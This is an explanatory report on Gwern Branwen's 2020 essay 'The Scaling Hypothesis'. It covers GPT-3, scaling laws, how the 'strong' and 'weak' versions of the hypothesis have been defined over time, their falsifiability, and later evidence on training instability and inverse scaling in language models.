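# Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay "The Scaling Hypothesis": its argument, its strong and weak versions, and how it has held up

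## What is the essay, and what prompted it?

*The Scaling Hypothesis* is a long essay on artificial intelligence by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer. It is dated 28 May 2020, the day OpenAI released the paper on its language model GPT-3. Branwen argues that neural networks become easier to train and more general as they grow, and that a machine with general intelligence may need little more than a simple network, varied data and a great deal of computing power. Branwen wrote that hardly anyone in the field took that idea seriously at the time.

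Branwen's home page lists AI, psychology and statistics as the site's main subjects, and its better-known pieces include neural-network poetry, writing on darknet markets, and blinded self-experiments. For *Gwern Branwen*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2024) interviewed Branwen in person and replaced Branwen's voice with a friend's on the recording to protect the pseudonym. Patel introduced Branwen as someone who had deeply influenced the people building AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that matches people across most intellectual work).

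The essay began as an item in Branwen's monthly newsletter, *May 2020 News* (2020), which now has a pointer to the separate page instead. 28 May is probably only the day Branwen started writing, since he already complains in the text that the announcement of GPT-3 had attracted almost no attention. He kept adding to the page for years. The summary at the top mentions people trying GPT-3 for themselves, which OpenAI first allowed that summer. One passage describes the competition as of 26 October 2020, when no other laboratory had come near GPT-3's size, and a footnote describes the situation as of December 2020. An appendix on whether language models count as agents discusses SayCan, a Google robotics system from 2022. In the section on future prospects, Branwen asks whether GPT-3 will start an arms race towards far larger models that learn from video and robotics as well as text. The question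 is followed by a bracketed reply, "Roughly, yes", dated 19 October 2025.

Judging Branwen's foresight requires knowing when each passage was written. A sentence from May 2020 about what larger models would do is a forecast, while the remarks on SayCan describe something that already existed. Many sentences are undated, including one on how a network moves from memorising to general rules, which cites a 2021 paper.

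### Parameters, loss and scaling laws

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. During training, the network makes a prediction, a program measures the error and adjusts each parameter to reduce the error slightly, and the cycle repeats many times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes. For large models, researchers often measure it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

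A language model's loss measures its error in predicting text, so lower is better. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. If the model gave the right word a probability of one half, the loss on that word is 1 bit. At one eighth it is 3 bits, and at certainty it is zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

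Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict raw text. Given "The capital of France is", it should learn to put most of its probability on "Paris". The next word in the document is the answer, so nobody has to label anything and any text can serve as training material.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as parameters, data or training compute grow. If every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about a tenth, the results lie on a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and researchers can extend that line to estimate the loss of a model that nobody has built yet. When people in this debate ask whether the curve has "bent", they mean whether larger models have started to do worse than the line predicts. The line predicts only loss, and in 2020 Branwen knew of no one who could predict which abilities come with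 a given loss.

### GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3. The largest earlier "dense" model, meaning one in which every parameter takes part in every prediction, had 17 billion. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2 but otherwise much like it. Both are Transformers, a type of network in which each position in a text draws on the earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes only a change in the attention patterns between the two. GPT-2 learned from web pages, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-3 on web pages, Wikipedia and books, according to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023). GPT-3 saw about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in training. Model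 size, data and compute all increased together, so we can't tell from GPT-3 alone how much each contributed.

Branwen says GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute to train, or roughly 3 × 10^23 operations. That is about twice OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program from some years earlier. He estimated the cost at around $5 million at list prices, which was extraordinary for a machine-learning experiment but very small next to the cost of a particle accelerator. Much of his impatience in the essay comes from the comparison with the accelerator.

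GPT-3 was interesting because people could give it a new task without training it further. The standard method until then was fine-tuning, which means taking a pretrained model and training it on thousands, sometimes hundreds of thousands, of labelled examples of one task. Brown and colleagues left GPT-3's parameters unchanged. Instead, they wrote an instruction and some worked examples into the prompt (the text the model continues from). For example, a prompt might contain several English sentences, each with its French translation, followed by one more English sentence for the model to translate. Using the model with no examples is called "zero-shot", with one example "one-shot", and with as many as fit, typically 10 to 100, "few-shot".

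GPT-3 generally did better when given more examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score equalled or beat those of the best fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. Larger models also gained more from examples. Across 42 benchmarks, average scores with several examples rose faster with model size than average scores with none. Brown and colleagues warn that this average is only a rough guide, and they report that even with examples, GPT-3 still struggled on some tasks, including a test of whether one sentence follows from another and two reading comprehension tests.

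### What surprised Branwen

Branwen first discusses GPT-3's ability to learn from its prompt, which he calls meta-learning, or learning how to learn. He argues that GPT-2 had learned how to do common language tasks, while GPT-3 had learned how to pick up new ones. This ability emerged from training that rewarded only next-token prediction, though OpenAI had not designed the network for it.

The line is a bit too sharp. Brown and colleagues describe GPT-2 as an earlier, weak attempt at the same thing. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, GPT-2 had scored 55, and GPT-3 scored 81.5 without any examples and 85.0 with several. Because loss had improved smoothly with scale, they thought it plausible that learning from the prompt would too, and they built GPT-3 to test this. Branwen's opening summary calls the meta-learning "unpredicted", which is truer of how much it improved than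 of the fact that it improved. Brown and colleagues also don't claim to know what the model is doing when it uses the examples. It may learn a task afresh or recognise one from its training, and they use "meta-learning" for either.

The scaling curve also surprised Branwen, who had expected a model of closer to 100 billion parameters. Branwen had thought that the big models after GPT-2, such as Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, showed the curve already starting to bend, so that by 100 billion it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 went well past that size and its loss stayed on the trend. The most forceful advocate of scaling outside OpenAI had therefore been too pessimistic about the very next step. Branwen reported this guess only after seeing the result, so it is better evidence of candour than of forecasting ability.

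Branwen gave a fuller history four years later in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*. GPT-3 had looked like the crucial test because it was among the largest scale-ups anyone had tried and because language, unlike Go, is not a narrow task. If scaling were bogus, the GPT-3 paper should have been dull. Branwen opened it, saw the few-shot chart within the first pages, and was convinced. Branwen then saw people on Twitter dismissing the model because it did not even beat the best existing systems, and recalled, "That made me so angry I had to write all this up." Branwen may have remembered the events as neater than they were, but the same grievance runs throughout the 2020 essay.

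### Where the ideas came from

Branwen presents the scaling hypothesis as an old belief of a few connectionists, the researchers who hoped to get intelligence out of networks of simple units, and does not claim to have invented it. Of these earlier thinkers, the essay gives the most space to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1998 forecast AI from the price of hardware. Moravec expected that powerful enough supercomputers would exist early but be reserved for physics, so AI would have to wait until a researcher could buy that much computing power for about $1,000. He projected that a machine at that price would rank somewhere between a lizard and a mouse in the 2010s and rival a human in the 2020s. Branwen compares this forecast with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many people treat as the start of the deep-learning era, which a graduate student trained on two gaming graphics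 cards in a computer worth perhaps $1,500. The match is striking, but it supports the claim about when neural networks would take off better than the animal comparisons, which depend on a contestable conversion between brains and chips.

When Branwen first read Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil in the mid-2000s, the idea that enough hardware would produce the right algorithm seemed ludicrous. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, was meanwhile using the same hardware trends to forecast a first generalist system around 2019 and AGI by 2030. In 2024, Branwen attributed the eventual change of mind to results that accumulated slowly through the 2010s, as datasets, networks and the number of graphics chips per experiment all gradually grew. After the essay came out, Branwen wanted to interview Moravec, and wrote *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) when a journalist secured the interview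 instead.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), published the short essay "The Bitter Lesson" in 2019. KubeDojo's *The Scaling Laws*, an online chapter on the period, lists it as the philosophical backdrop to what followed. Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI and concluded that general methods that use more computation beat methods that build in human knowledge, however much researchers prefer the latter. Branwen treats this lesson as nearly the same as the scaling hypothesis. The two differ, though, because Sutton's lesson is about which kind of method wins in the long run, and one can accept it while thinking that the winning method has yet to appear.

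Two papers supplied the measurements. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published an early study of scaling laws, which reported regular curves three years before GPT-3. Branwen thinks it should have been the most important paper of the year. He told Patel that it showed the laws going on practically forever, though no finite set of experiments could show that. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", with clean curves for loss against parameters, data and compute. Kaplan and McCandlish also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, so GPT-3 was in part a test of their own curve, at a size well beyond the models they had fitted it to.

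### The argument in outline

Branwen's reasoning is easy to lose among the jokes and the long footnotes. Put plainly, it runs like this:

1. GPT-3 has almost the same design as GPT-2, yet it can do things that GPT-2 could barely do, and its loss is still on the line.
2. The same pattern appears in image recognition, games and robotics. Larger networks with more data and harder problems train more stably, generalise better and gain abilities that nobody built in. Branwen calls this the "blessings of scale".
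3. A likely reason is that a large network contains a vast number of small candidate solutions. Memorised answers do well at first, but on enough varied data they become too bulky, and a general rule turns out to be the simplest thing that still predicts well.
4. Human writing is varied enough to push a network that far. Spelling and grammar yield the early gains in prediction, and the last small gains depend on logic, common sense and a grasp of what other people are thinking.
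5. So, once there is an architecture that scales, training ever larger networks should be enough to produce ever more sophisticated behaviour. This is the strong scaling hypothesis, and Branwen contrasts it with a weak one, attributed to DeepMind, on which researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece.
6. The hardware and the money for much larger models already existed in 2020. Most laboratories lacked the conviction to use them, in Branwen's view, and the experts who waved the idea away had no theory that would have predicted GPT-3.

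## What do "strong" and "weak" mean in the essay, and how have the words changed since?

Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis is that researchers first need a scalable architecture, such as self-attention or convolutions. After that they can "simply train ever larger" networks, and more and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge "as the easiest way to optimize for all the tasks & data". An architecture is the plan for how a network's units connect. Self-attention is the mechanism in Transformers like GPT-3, and a convolution is a small filter that an image-recognition network slides across a whole picture. Each repeats one simple operation everywhere, which Branwen likens to the brain, on the theory that the brain uses much the same learning procedure throughout. Branwen adds that a powerful network is just a weak one scaled up, much as a human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain.

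The claim is narrower than "bigger is better" because, according to the hypothesis, networks learn general rules only when those are the easiest way to do well on their tasks. That happens when the tasks are so varied that memorised answers would take up too much room, so size alone is not enough. Training an enormous network on one narrow task would not test the hypothesis.

Branwen gives two architectures as examples but does not insist on either. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he says that recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time, probably would have worked too, but at greater cost. He gives no way to tell whether an architecture is scalable other than scaling it. If a network stopped improving, a defender could therefore keep the hypothesis by saying that the network had the wrong architecture.

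The definition also doesn't specify a size. In 2020, Branwen thought models with trillions of parameters were affordable, at perhaps $10 million to $100 million each, and he expected someone to go 100 to 1,000 times beyond GPT-3. Yet the summary at the top of the page places intelligence at a "(currently) unreachable scale", without saying how far off that is.

Branwen's definition covers any tasks and any data, though many people take the hypothesis to be about predicting text. He called GPT-3 a big part of AGI but "not the whole picture", and described OpenAI's bet as simple reinforcement learning on top of large, simple networks. The successor he imagined would learn from video and robotics as well as text, and would form the core of an agent that plans and learns by reward on thousands of tasks. So the strong hypothesis, as he wrote it, includes training by reward. But a planning agent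 involves much more machinery than the word "simply" suggests, and Branwen doesn't say how much can be added before the result no longer counts as a victory for scale.

The definition also doesn't include AGI. The claim about AGI is in the summary, and a reader could accept the definition but doubt that claim, because behaviour might keep getting more sophisticated without ever amounting to AGI.

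### The view attributed to DeepMind

In the essay, the "weak scaling hypothesis" is a rival plan for building AGI, though the name sounds like a more cautious version of the same idea, such as "larger models will keep getting better". Branwen attributes the plan to DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, and a footnote narrows this to Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive. Branwen was unsure whether to include Shane Legg, who had long based his AGI forecasts on growing computing power.

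According to the weak hypothesis, researchers must "find the right algorithms" and in effect rebuild a mammalian brain module by module, inventing and tuning each one separately. The modules will be very large and expensive, so computing power matters a great deal, partly because researchers need it to search for the algorithms. Once a module works, they can scale it up. On this view, nothing magical separates humans from chimpanzees or rodents, since all of them face the same basic problems, such as exploring, remembering, modelling the world and learning how to learn. Rats are easier to experiment on, and a laboratory that had built a rat-level general intelligence would only need to scale it up to reach a human level.

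Branwen thought this explained DeepMind's interest in neuroscience and its work on programs like Agent57, an Atari-playing system that combines many separate techniques. He thought it also explained why DeepMind had not built GPT-3, although it had the hardware, the money and the people. DeepMind was willing to spend heavily once it had an architecture that seemed to scale, as with AlphaZero for board games and AlphaStar for the video game StarCraft II. Otherwise, he expected it to keep adding components for another decade or two.

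Branwen's label for DeepMind is an outsider's reading. He introduces it with "what we might call" and infers the laboratory's convictions largely from its projects. By 2022 DeepMind was itself publishing scaling laws for language models, so at best the label fits the DeepMind of 2020.

Both hypotheses describe a path to AGI through enormous amounts of computing, but they differ on how much people must invent along the way. On the weak view, for example, learning to learn is one of the problems for which someone must find an algorithm. Yet GPT-3 picked up at least a form of it from predicting the next word, which is why Branwen treated GPT-3 as evidence for the strong view over the weak one. But that evidence concerns only one ability, and someone at DeepMind could have accepted it and still expected to design long-term memory by hand.

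The two claims also differ in logical form, because the strong hypothesis is about what is sufficient for AGI (a scalable architecture, size and varied data) and the weak one is about what is necessary (the invention of many separate algorithms). A single uniform network that reached AGI would therefore disprove the weak hypothesis. The strong hypothesis could still be true if DeepMind reached AGI with a brain-like assembly of modules, since the simpler route might also have worked. When Branwen writes "the scaling hypothesis" with no adjective, he means the strong one, and he says DeepMind does not believe in it the way people at OpenAI do.

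### How the words drifted

Later writers used the same terms for different claims. In August 2020, *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a paper on how to tell when AGI is within reach of a crash programme, described a hypothesis that GPT-3 falls short of human performance mainly because it has too few parameters. Under this hypothesis, several orders of magnitude more parameters, data and compute would produce AGI, whether at GPT-5 or at GPT-12. This version specifies the GPT series, where Branwen left the choice of architecture open, and predicts AGI rather than "ever more sophisticated behavior". The forum post *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* disputes a looser view, that AGI will come from more or less simply scaling existing methods. That view allows for a somewhat different architecture or some extra ingredient.

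The meaning of "weak" has changed more than that of "strong", probably because Branwen's choice of word was unfortunate. The weak version of a claim normally follows from the strong version, but Branwen's two versions contradict each other. Readers who see the terms without having read the essay will assume that "weak" means something milder than Branwen intended.

Two online explainers that share whole passages show how the meaning of "weak" has shifted. *AI Safety 101*, a textbook chapter from about 2024, still quotes Branwen's sentence about rebuilding a mammalian brain, but it explains the weak hypothesis as the view that computation is a main bottleneck and that other factors, like architecture, might also be vital. *Scaling*, a chapter of the AI Safety Atlas, also credits its definitions to Branwen but omits the quotation. It defines the weak hypothesis as the view that scale remains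 the main driver of progress, while targeted improvements, none of them a fundamental breakthrough, clear particular bottlenecks. This is nearly the reverse of the view Branwen attributed to DeepMind, that most of the fundamental pieces were still undiscovered.

A personal research note, also titled *The Scaling Hypothesis*, describes how the terms were used as of April 2026, when its author last checked the references. In the note, "strong" means that continued scaling, with suitable further training after pretraining, will produce AGI. "Weak" means that gains will continue but AGI needs changes to the architecture or the training objective. The note adds an "anti-scaling" position, which holds that language models that learn by predicting text cannot reach AGI even in principle.

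In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) use "strong" and "weak" for a different distinction. Their weak hypothesis is that loss on data held back from training (test loss) falls as a power law in training compute. Their strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. Neither claim is about how much people must invent. The glossary of a biology paper, *Molecular causality in the advent of foundation models* (2024), gives both meanings in one entry: performance rises with data, and the term has "recently" also come to cover the emergence of complex behaviours. Branwen's 2020 definition was already about emerging behaviour.

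The table compares the paired definitions. Only Rushing and Gomez-Lavin discuss refutation at length, and the other entries in the last column follow from the definitions.

| Source | "Weak" | "Strong" | What would refute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branwen, *The Scaling Hypothesis* | People must invent brain-like algorithms piece by piece; each piece then scales | Given a scalable architecture, ever larger networks and varied data are enough | Weak: one uniform network reaches AGI. Strong: every candidate architecture stalls, however large |
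| *AI Safety 101* | Compute is a main bottleneck; architecture may also be vital | More scale, data and types of data will resolve most current limitations | Weak: AGI turns out to need little compute. Strong: major limitations persist at far larger scale |
| *Scaling* | Scale is the main driver, with targeted improvements that are not fundamental | Scaling current architectures is enough for transformative AI | Weak: progress needs a fundamental breakthrough. Strong: progress needs a new architecture or algorithm |
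| Rushing and Gomez-Lavin | Test loss falls as a power law in compute | New cognitive abilities emerge sharply and unpredictably as loss falls | Weak: the loss curve flattens. Strong: nothing, in their view |
| 2026 research note, *The Scaling Hypothesis* | Gains continue, but AGI needs a new architecture or objective | Scaling plus further training produces AGI | Weak: gains stop, or AGI arrives without such changes. Strong: scaled models stall short of AGI |

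The differences affect who belongs to which camp and how evidence is classified. *Scaling* lists an architecture proposed by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, as a plan that might support the weak hypothesis, while the 2026 note places LeCun in the anti-scaling camp. *Scaling* also cites an estimate that better algorithms account for about 35% of performance gains in language models and greater scale for the other 65%. It offers the estimate first as support for the strong hypothesis and then, openly, as support for the weak one, so the estimate doesn't help in choosing between them.

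*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) more cleanly separates the question of whether scaling laws will continue to deliver gains in capability from the question of whether those capabilities will be enough for general intelligence. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* illustrates the difference well by comparing scaling to building a ladder. A ladder's height grows in proportion to the material you put into it, but that doesn't make ladders a way to reach the moon.

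In this report, the strong hypothesis is Branwen's claim that size and varied data are enough once a scalable architecture exists. Branwen's weak hypothesis is the plan he attributed to DeepMind, in which people must invent modules one at a time. Many later writers use "weak" to mean roughly that more compute keeps lowering loss or improving performance, which this report calls the continued-gains claim. The strong hypothesis depends on continued gains, at least up to the scale it needs. Someone who prefers DeepMind's plan can also accept the continued-gains claim, since that plan relies on each module to scale.

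### Can anyone refute the strong hypothesis?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think the weak claim, as they define it, is testable but dull, while the strong claim is interesting but untestable. Their weak claim has the form L = aCᵏ, where L is test loss, C is training compute, a is a constant and k is a negative number. They cite exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. At −0.07, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 15% (10^−0.07 ≈ 0.85). At −0.35, it cuts the loss by 55%. Anyone with the money can test the claim by training a larger model and checking whether its loss fits the formula. The claim would be false if loss stopped falling as compute grew.

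In their statement of the test, they give the range for the exponent as −0.1 to −0.35. The GPT-3 formula Branwen uses has an exponent of −0.048, so on a literal reading GPT-3 had refuted their weak hypothesis four years before they published it. Dropping the range fixes this, and a flattening curve would still refute the hypothesis.

They call this claim "empirically uninteresting" because people care about lower loss only for the abilities they expect it to bring. This somewhat understates the claim's value, since, as they explain, engineers use scaling laws to choose the size of a model and its dataset before paying for an expensive training run. But the laws don't predict how intelligent the resulting model will be.

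Their case against the strong claim starts from a definition of emergence in which an ability appears sharply, going from almost nothing to near its best, and nobody can easily predict when. A testable hypothesis has to state in advance which ability will appear and at what scale. Supporters can't do this if unpredictability is part of the hypothesis, so they are left with only the premise that larger models may bring new abilities. When a new model shows none, they can always wait for the next. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin contrast this with cognitive science, where researchers who talk of emergence start from abilities that humans are known to have and try to explain how simpler processes produce them.

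They have a further worry about measurement. A test of human intelligence works because people's scores on many different tasks correlate, which suggests a common ability behind them. Commentators have given GPT-4 an IQ of 150 and Claude 3 an IQ of 100, but the models' answers lack the pattern that makes the score meaningful for people. Likewise, there is an evolutionary story about why apes would need to track what others are thinking, and no such story about language models. A forecast that the next model will understand other minds is thus hard to check even with a date on it. (They also raise the dispute over whether sudden abilities are an artefact of scoring.)

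One step in this argument is weaker than it looks. If sharpness and unpredictability are part of the claim, then evidence of smooth, predictable improvement counts against it, and Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite such evidence. They could reply that other abilities might still appear suddenly in a larger model. But then their objection would be that the claim sets no limit on scale, which has little to do with unpredictability.

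The charge about unpredictability mostly does not apply to Branwen's wording, because his definition does not require abilities to appear suddenly or without warning. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin do not cite the essay. Branwen did stress how little anyone could foresee. He asked what larger models would learn and answered "I don't know". In a footnote from December 2020, he complained that almost no researcher would go on record about which abilities a model with 1, 10 or 100 trillion parameters would have. These remarks describe what people knew in 2020, so finding a way to forecast abilities would not weaken the strong hypothesis.

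Branwen's definition is vague. It names no ability, size or date, "ever more sophisticated" fits almost any improvement, and the proviso about architecture can excuse almost any failure. It therefore doesn't meet the standard he sets for sceptics, whom he asks, "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?" He does give one number himself. From the graphs in the GPT-3 paper, he judged that WinoGrande, a test in which a model must work out what an ambiguous word refers to, would fall by 10 trillion parameters. Someone could check that forecast after settling what score counts as falling. But a failure on one benchmark would hardly have refuted the whole hypothesis, and a success would be better evidence for continued gains than for the hypothesis as a whole.

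Branwen is more helpful where he lists ways pretraining might have failed. It might have required more text than exists, or impossibly large models. The architecture might have levelled off at poor performance, or the network might have kept learning facts and surface patterns without ever learning to reason. An experimenter could observe any of these failures, and each would count heavily against the strong hypothesis in any practical form.

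The word "practical" is essential because a useful version of the strong hypothesis needs a limit on data and compute. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* describes an imaginary program that stores all its training text in a table and looks up what most often came next after any passage. With enough text and storage, it would eventually predict as well as anything could, but nobody could ever build it. The claim that a method will eventually succeed is therefore true of hopeless methods too. Branwen saw the same danger in theoretical designs for AI that would need a computer larger than the universe.

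One such version is that by the end of 2030, a Transformer that learns only by prediction and reward, with no new kind of component and at most a million times GPT-3's compute, will match professionals on a list of tasks fixed beforehand. The forecast would be false if someone trained that system and it failed, but it would remain untested if nobody paid for the training run. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin similarly recommend predicting particular abilities at particular scales, using varied measures, and publicly registering the hypothesis before the experiment. Tasks drawn from real work would also ease their worry about measurement, since they accept that reliable success in action is ultimately how ability shows.

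A defender could respond to a failed forecast by raising the ceiling tenfold, but that would be a new forecast. Each such failure would make the general hypothesis less believable, though none could refute it alone.

The hardest term to define is "no new kind of component". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a pessimistic view that current architectures may be unable even to invent the architectures that could reach AGI. If a scaled-up network could instead design a successor that reached AGI, scaling would have led to AGI with no further human insight, but through an invention that the original architecture lacked. Branwen's definition doesn't settle whether that counts as a success, so people betting on it would have to agree on that first.

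## What are the "blessings of scale", and which of them have held?

*The Scaling Hypothesis* uses "blessings of scale" to mean the faster, better and more stable learning that comes when the network, compute, data and problem all grow together. In most research, small things are hard and large things are impossible, but a problem that no small network can solve may become straightforward at a scale of millions or billions. According to Branwen, training first stops breaking down, then the network copes with cases it has never seen, and eventually it learns how to learn new tasks.

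His examples of stability include two systems that trained with very large batches. A batch is the set of examples over which a program averages the error before it adjusts its parameters, so larger batches make the adjustments less noisy. OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, trained stably with batches of millions. BigGAN generated images by training two networks against each other, a method known for collapsing partway through training. It was nevertheless stable when trained on JFT-300M, Google's collection of some 300 million images.

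Gwern cites CoinRun and Procgen as evidence that scale improves generalisation. These are video games in which a program can generate as many new levels as an experimenter wants. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned to solve those levels individually and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to solve levels they had never seen. Large image classifiers such as Google's BiT also transferred better to new sets of pictures, tolerated distortion better and made mistakes more like those people make.

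Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand, is an example of meta-learning outside language. OpenAI trained its network on millions of randomly varied simulations. The network learned to probe its current hand and surroundings, and to keep the results in its working memory while it acted. GPT-3 does the same kind of thing on a larger scale when it uses examples in its prompt.

The examples differ in what grew, though. In CoinRun it was the number of levels, in Dactyl the variety of the simulations, and in OpenAI Five the batch size. The list is therefore at least as strong evidence for more varied training as for larger networks. Branwen also compiled it from successes, so later results are a fairer test.

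### Stability

Teams that trained larger language models after 2020 kept running into loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss partway through training. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) recounts how Google's researchers saw dozens of spikes while training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. The researchers restarted from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of text. When they later fed the skipped text to the model, no spike followed, so the text alone did not cause the spikes.

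Molybog and colleagues, who worked at Meta, then trained four models of their own. Those with 7 and 30 billion parameters never diverged explosively, the one with 65 billion was moderately unstable, and the one with 546 billion had prominent spikes, though it recovered from most of them within a dozen or so steps. They attribute the instability to Adam, the standard algorithm for turning errors into adjustments. In their account, Adam can enter a state in which its steps are large but almost unrelated to the direction that would reduce the loss, and deep models with large batches are the most prone to it. This account fits poorly with the essay, which treats large batches as a source of stability and Adam as a simple algorithm that works fine at scale. But Meta's largest model also had 32 times the batch size of its smallest and more than three times as many layers, so we can't tell from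 four runs which change caused the instability.

Training stability differed between two models of nearly the same size. When the loss diverged on *OPT* (2022), which has 175 billion parameters, Meta's team had to lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and restart from earlier checkpoints. The team also reported at least 35 manual restarts due to hardware failures. *BLOOM* (2022), an open model with 176 billion parameters, had a single loss spike and recovered quickly.

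A controlled experiment is more informative than these anecdotes. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small models of different sizes at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and measured how much higher the final loss was, on average, than the best in that range. This sensitivity rose with model size, so larger models tolerated a narrower range of learning rates. It rose faster when they added layers than when they made layers wider. Even tiny models, including one with 2.4 million parameters, failed in the same ways as large ones when the learning rate was high enough.

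One of their fixes rescales the quantities that the attention mechanism compares. With it, a model with 1.2 billion parameters could train at a learning rate of 0.3, although sensitivity to the learning rate still rose with model size. They also showed that engineers can sometimes predict divergence. Every run in which the largest attention score passed about 10,000 had diverged. By extrapolating from smaller models, they predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed that score at a learning rate of 0.01 without the fix, and it diverged when they trained it. Their experiments cover slow divergence but not the fast spikes that occurred when PaLM was trained.

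Later reports mostly agree that larger models are less stable to train. In *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025), a model with 1.6 billion active parameters had far more loss spikes than one with 0.4 billion. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports no spikes in networks with fewer than ten layers, and more spikes as depth increased. At 1.6 trillion parameters, the Chinese company DeepSeek met "notable instability challenges", according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Going back to a checkpoint stopped the spikes only temporarily. DeepSeek's engineers traced them to extreme values in the "mixture-of-experts" layers, where a router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. They capped those values and, after a spike, had the router use slightly older parameters for a time. Both measures worked, though DeepSeek doesn't fully understand why.

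*K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, is the most detailed record, and it complicates the trend. It covers six open models and counts how often each run had to go back further than its latest checkpoint. The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, needed 13.8 such rollbacks per 100,000 steps in its first phase and 4.6 in its second. At one point an automatic monitor restarted it more than forty times from the same checkpoint, and training got past that point only after a deeper rollback. But the 32- and 36-billion-parameter models needed at most 1.2 rollbacks per 100,000 steps, while the 7-billion-parameter model needed 3.9, so size clearly isn't the only factor.

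Training for longer, on more data, can make a run less stable, which is the reverse of the blessing. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, studied models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found failures they call "time bombs", in which a run looks healthy for most of its length, and then its loss climbs and never recovers. In one experiment they trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about twelve times the amount usually recommended for using compute efficiently. At high learning rates, the raw scores behind the model's predictions kept growing until low-precision arithmetic could no longer represent the differences between them accurately. Computing the last layer more precisely prevented the failure over the lengths they tested.

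The claim that simply enlarging a network makes it "stabler" has failed for language models. Engineers have kept ever larger training runs going with checkpoints, monitors and special fixes, often without knowing what caused the problems. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists the mechanism behind spikes in large training runs as an open problem.

### Generalisation and learning from the prompt

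*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the most direct challenge to the claim that larger models generalise better, a contest with prizes of up to $100,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse. The organisers tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute ranged from 10^18 to 10^23 operations. Of 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes, but none met the criteria for strength and importance needed to win a grand or second prize. This is mild evidence that generalisation usually improves with size.

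The winning tasks are easy for people, who agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time. In one, the model must repeat a sentence that contains a typo. Small models usually copy it, while larger ones tend to correct it, and even GPT-4 did so in one example. In another, the prompt redefines π as 462, and the model must answer a question that depends on the new value. McKenzie and colleagues think that larger models rely more on what they absorbed in training, even when the prompt contradicts it. This is in tension with Branwen's expectation that scale would push networks past memorised answers.

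In other tasks the model imitates bad human logic or answers an easier question than the one in the prompt. For example, when someone adds "not" to a quiz question, a model may answer the original question. Examples in the prompt can also mislead a model. In Hindsight Neglect, they show several bets in which the sensible choice happened to pay off. The model must then judge a bet in which the sensible choice lost, and larger models are more likely to judge it by the outcome.

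Many of these curves turned upward with a larger model. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, which had about five times the training compute of any model in the original contest. Performance still fell with size on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. Wei and colleagues suggest that a small model can do neither the real task nor an easier distractor task, a medium-sized model does the distractor task instead of the real one, and a large model can do the real one. They did not test this explanation. They also warn that a U-shaped curve doesn't mean the large model does the task well, because the largest model was often no better than the smallest.

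A single worked example in the prompt was enough to stop the decline on the remaining four tasks, and examples that spelled out the reasoning helped further. So whether performance improves or declines with size can depend on how the prompt is written. McKenzie and colleagues also found that performance on a task about ignoring instructions hidden in the input first improved with size and then got worse. Testing only the smaller models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the larger ones.

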